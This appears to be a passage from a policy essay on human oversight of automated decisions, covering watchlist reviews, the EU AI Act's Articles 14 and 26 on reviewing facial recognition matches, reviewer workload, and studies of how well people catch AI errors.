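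The ruling may make agencies less willing to remove people who sue. Before it, an agency could hope to end a lawsuit by removing the person from the watchlist, but removal alone no longer ends the case. Agencies are also more likely to have to defend weak entries in court, which should discourage them from making such entries.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Terrorist Watchlist* in August 2025. According to HSToday's *GAO*, it found that people can still be mistaken for someone on the list, or remain on it when this is no longer warranted. In an earlier report, from March 2025, the GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies. Outside supervision has meanwhile weakened. By April 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702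 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### Entries that expire

Entries could expire after two years unless an official signs a written reason for renewing them. A name would then come off the list if no one acted.

For a list of one million people, this would mean 500,000 reviews a year. At half an hour each, they would take 250,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 150 people. Reviewers with that little time would probably renew most entries without much thought, and they might let the entry for a real threat expire.

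The government could start by reviewing the 6,000 or so Americans on the list. At four hours each, 3,000 reviews a year would take 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. Four hours is enough time to telephone the agent who made the nomination, which nobody did before revoking Ibrahim's visa.

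## What the rules require of human reviewers

Laws on human review tend to cover who does the checking and what power that person has, while agencies mostly decide whether a reviewer gets half an hour or four hours to check a watchlist entry. One detailed example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people's faces in a crowd. The Act doesn't govern police and schools in Britain or the United States, but the cases there are a good test of its wording.

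An organisation can't escape these requirements by leaving the final decision to a person. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. The Act's articles on human oversight don't apply directly to airport explosives detectors, because these come under separate EU law on aviation security.

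### Powers that need an alert to act on

Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it mainly binds the provider, the company that develops it. The provider must make effective oversight possible, either by building safeguards into the system or by identifying measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

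- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Most of these powers are useful only after the system has produced an output to question. Reviewers at Antioch High School couldn't have helped even with all of them, because the software gave no alert to override. The duty to let people monitor performance is more relevant to misses. But an operator can't see a falling hit rate on the screen, so the deployer would need seeded tests, in which known people walk past the cameras. Article 14 doesn't mention such tests. At Kenwood, a stop button wouldn't have helped, since it would have switched off the gun detector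 without recalling the police cars.

Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In one face-matching experiment, people followed the computer's labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. A provider could probably achieve more by changing the display, for example by hiding similarity scores until the reviewer has compared the faces.

### Two people for every match

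Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The railway station example shows the effect this rule can have. The software gives 16 true alerts and about 100 false ones, and misses four wanted people. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of true alerts, rejects 60% of false ones, spends 10 seconds on each alert and makes mistakes independently of the other. The second reviewer sees only the alerts the first accepts.

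| | One reviewer | Two reviewers who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts confirmed, of 16 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
| False alerts confirmed, of 100 | 40 | 16 |
| Wanted people who trigger no alert | 4 | 4 |
| Total checking time | 19 minutes | 28 minutes |

The second reviewer prevents 24 wrongful stops with nine minutes of work, but also causes one or two more wanted people to be missed, which lowers the share found from 72% to 65%. That trade-off looks worthwhile in most circumstances. But the rule applies only to identifications the system has made, so it can't recover any of the four people the software missed.

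The benefit also depends on the two people making different mistakes. If both find the same lookalikes convincing, the second reviewer removes none of the 40 false matches that the first let through. The Act's explanation of the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 doesn't define "separately", so it is unclear whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, people accepted about a third more false matches when shown the label "same person". Knowing that a colleague has confirmed a match may influence a second reviewer in the same way.

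### The exception for police and border guards

The two-person rule applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover the authorities that can arrest or deport somebody after a false match. Article 14 doesn't define what would make a second check disproportionate.

The best argument for the exception is that a second check takes time. Two ten-second checks, one after the other, take 20 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 metres. A small patrol could lose the person in that time. The reviewers could work in parallel, but then both would have to check every alert. The Act already bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, but allows some searches, such as those for missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

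The need for speed is a poor reason to exempt detectives who search stored photographs from the rule requiring a second comparison. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams ten months after the match, so a second comparison would not have delayed them. A country could reasonably waive the rule for urgent searches on the street and keep it for searches after the event.

### What deployers owe their reviewers

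The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.

"Authority" is the most useful word here, but it doesn't specify what reviewers must have authority over. At Kenwood, the people who cancelled the alert had authority over it but not over the police precinct. An agency could give its reviewers full control of the software and still leave them unable to stop the consequences of an alert.

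Article 26 has additional rules for police who run facial recognition on recorded images. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a court or an independent authority, and they must request it within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led to Williams would probably have fallen under that exception, since police were trying to identify a man in a shop's video.

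Police must also record every such search in the case file, which should make searches harder to hide from defendants. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of the system, and this ban has no exception for disproportionate burdens. It would have applied to Angela Lipps's arrest if, as her complaint alleges, the match was the only evidence against her.

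A rule against arresting someone "solely" on a face recognition match is weak because a lineup can satisfy it, and Detroit police could point to a lineup when they arrested Williams. The city now requires independent evidence even before a lineup. This can catch errors that the EU's two-person rule may miss, since a second reviewer looks at the same two pictures and may make the same mistake. A record showing that the suspect was in another state, for example, doesn't depend on the face.

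### No limit on alerts, shifts or time

Neither article limits the number of alerts per reviewer, the length of a shift or the speed of decisions. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who gets an alert every 32 seconds lacks "the necessary support", but the deployer could reply that the law sets no maximum alert rate.

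Other rules set numerical limits. EU law limits X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of screening before a break or a change of task. In Britain, College of Policing guidance recommends a false-alert rate of at most 0.1% for live facial recognition. This rate indirectly limits how many false alerts an operator has to clear from a given crowd, but it doesn't cap the size of the crowd.

A single workload limit for every high-risk system would make little sense, because comparing two faces may take ten seconds while reviewing a watchlist entry can take hours. The law could require each deployer to set its own limit and justify it. If a check takes 30 seconds and reviewers should spend at most 75% of their time on alerts, one reviewer can handle 90 alerts an hour. Two reviewers who both check every alert can also handle only 90. The deployer would have to decide in advance what happens when a 91st alert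 arrives within the hour, for example whether a supervisor calls in more staff or raises the alert threshold.

### Duties that start in 2027, or 2030, or never

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

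Systems already in use by then and meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police force that installs one in November 2027 has almost three years. A private company that installs the same system on the same day never has to comply unless the design later changes significantly. This encourages buyers to install systems before the deadline and discourages vendors from making significant changes to old designs.

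A weaker duty already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes them as still to come in July 2026. Once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The standards may therefore matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 14.

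Some guidance is available in the meantime. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers which systems count as high-risk, but it isn't binding and leaves the requirements themselves to later guidelines. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has gone further with its *Human oversight guideline*, which works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and has a part on biometric identification.

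### Does a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they can't. In his view, requiring human review also does harm. It reassures the public about a faulty system that an agency might otherwise have had to justify or abandon, and it lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

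Green's empirical claim that people can't oversee algorithms is partly right for surveillance. Airport screeners working with a detector found fewer disguised bombs than the detector alone, because they dismissed so many true alerts. But the same kind of screeners found most of the ordinary bombs that their detector left unmarked, and the district's reviewers at Kenwood recognised a crisp packet in under two minutes. People can do some oversight tasks well, so the claim is too strong as a general rule, though it is close to the truth for operators who are supposed to catch misses but see only alerts.

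Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human review. The statements after the school incidents fit it quite well. Omnilert and the district both said the Kenwood process had worked as intended, a defence that the review step made possible. Without the review requirement, though, an agency might still have bought the same software and sent its alerts straight to the police. Removing the requirement without replacing it could easily make things worse, and Green doesn't propose that.

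### Giving reviewers a job they can do

One reply to Green is that people often fail because their work is badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework by Sterz and colleagues under which a person oversees a system effectively only if they can change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, are in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly.

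These conditions help distinguish failures that look alike. An alert, conscientious operator at the railway station could send an officer after a wanted man but doesn't know that the software has missed him. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers knew that the alert was false but couldn't stop the police. Training on automation bias would not have fixed either problem.

Faas and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people who had experience marking student work. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves and later described this as inefficient. Some felt useless, bored or stressed.

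They then designed screens they would have preferred. Several groups sorted the answers so reviewers could start with unusual or borderline cases, or those where the AI was least confident. Two groups dropped the accept-or-reject decision for each test because it drew them back into grading. Another suggestion was to review the AI's general grading policy rather than individual marks. Faas and colleagues used these ideas and research on job design to derive 12 considerations, including clear responsibilities, feedback on the effect of interventions, and a manageable load.

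The study didn't measure whether any of these designs helped people find more errors, and 12 participants are too few to show what reviewers in general need. A reviewer who is grading can also return to a doubtful case later, while a surveillance operator can't do so once a passer-by has left the station.

Sorting by confidence could still be useful in surveillance. During quiet periods, the software could show an operator the faces that scored just below the threshold. In the station example, a lower threshold finds three more wanted people but adds nearly three hours of checking. A mostly idle operator has time for this, provided the software stops showing these faces when the station gets busy. But each extra face could lead to a wrongful stop, so the operator would need to be strict about confirming a match.

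### Scrutiny after a visible failure

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people notice an AI system's silent mistakes. Thirty-six people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

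They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In the rest, they had often rerun an example that would work with or without the defect. They also judged their own success poorly, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed.

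Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that seeing the agent fail made people more careful, and that a single success undid the effect.

The result is fragile because only six people had the correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, which is 37% rather than 40%.

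If the effect is real, it would be a problem for operators of accurate systems. The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition gave about 200 true alerts for each false one in 2024–25, so any extra care officers took after a mistake would have faded long before they needed it again. Applying findings from short programming tasks to comparing faces on a street is a large step, and the argument also assumes that officers learned of each mistake.

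The experiment is a better guide to airport screeners than to the operator at the railway station. When a defect was silent, the participant still had the faulty code on the screen, much as a screener has the unmarked bag. The station operator never examines a person the system missed. Silent defects appeared in a third of the tasks, and participants spent minutes on each task. Real threats are far rarer and screeners decide in seconds, so screeners should find it harder to stay suspicious.

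The most hopeful result is that participants improved, resolving 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them between the two sets which of their solutions had failed. Practice may explain part of the gain. Threat image projection gives screeners similar feedback, but most other operators never learn what they missed.

### Evidence before deployment

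Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, which could justify a demand for evidence that they do. But it contains no measure of effectiveness, so a provider could cite a clear display and a stop button as proof of compliance. A proper test would compare the system's performance with and without reviewers, at the pace and staffing the deployer plans to use. It would need to include both false alerts and planted targets that the system misses.

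Agencies can't wait for this evidence to accumulate in use. Suppose a force wants to know what share of false alerts its officers reject, to within 10 percentage points. If the true share is 60%, it needs about 92 false alerts (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²). The Met had 12 in 2025, so at that rate it would need more than seven years to collect enough. A force with accurate software would have to stage the test with pairs of lookalikes, without telling its officers which alerts are real.

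A test before deployment can also go out of date. Essex Police's supplier changed its software after the trial in Chelmsford, and any force can quickly change its threshold or staffing. So approval would have to lapse after a major change, or the agency would have to repeat the test every year or so.

Institutional review has one clear success among the cases here. When the US government examined the whole no-fly list in 2006–07, it decided to remove about half of the records, far more than individual complaints had achieved. But institutions also need people and time. By April 2026, the board that oversees US counterterrorism programmes had only one member left, too few to examine an agency's evidence well.
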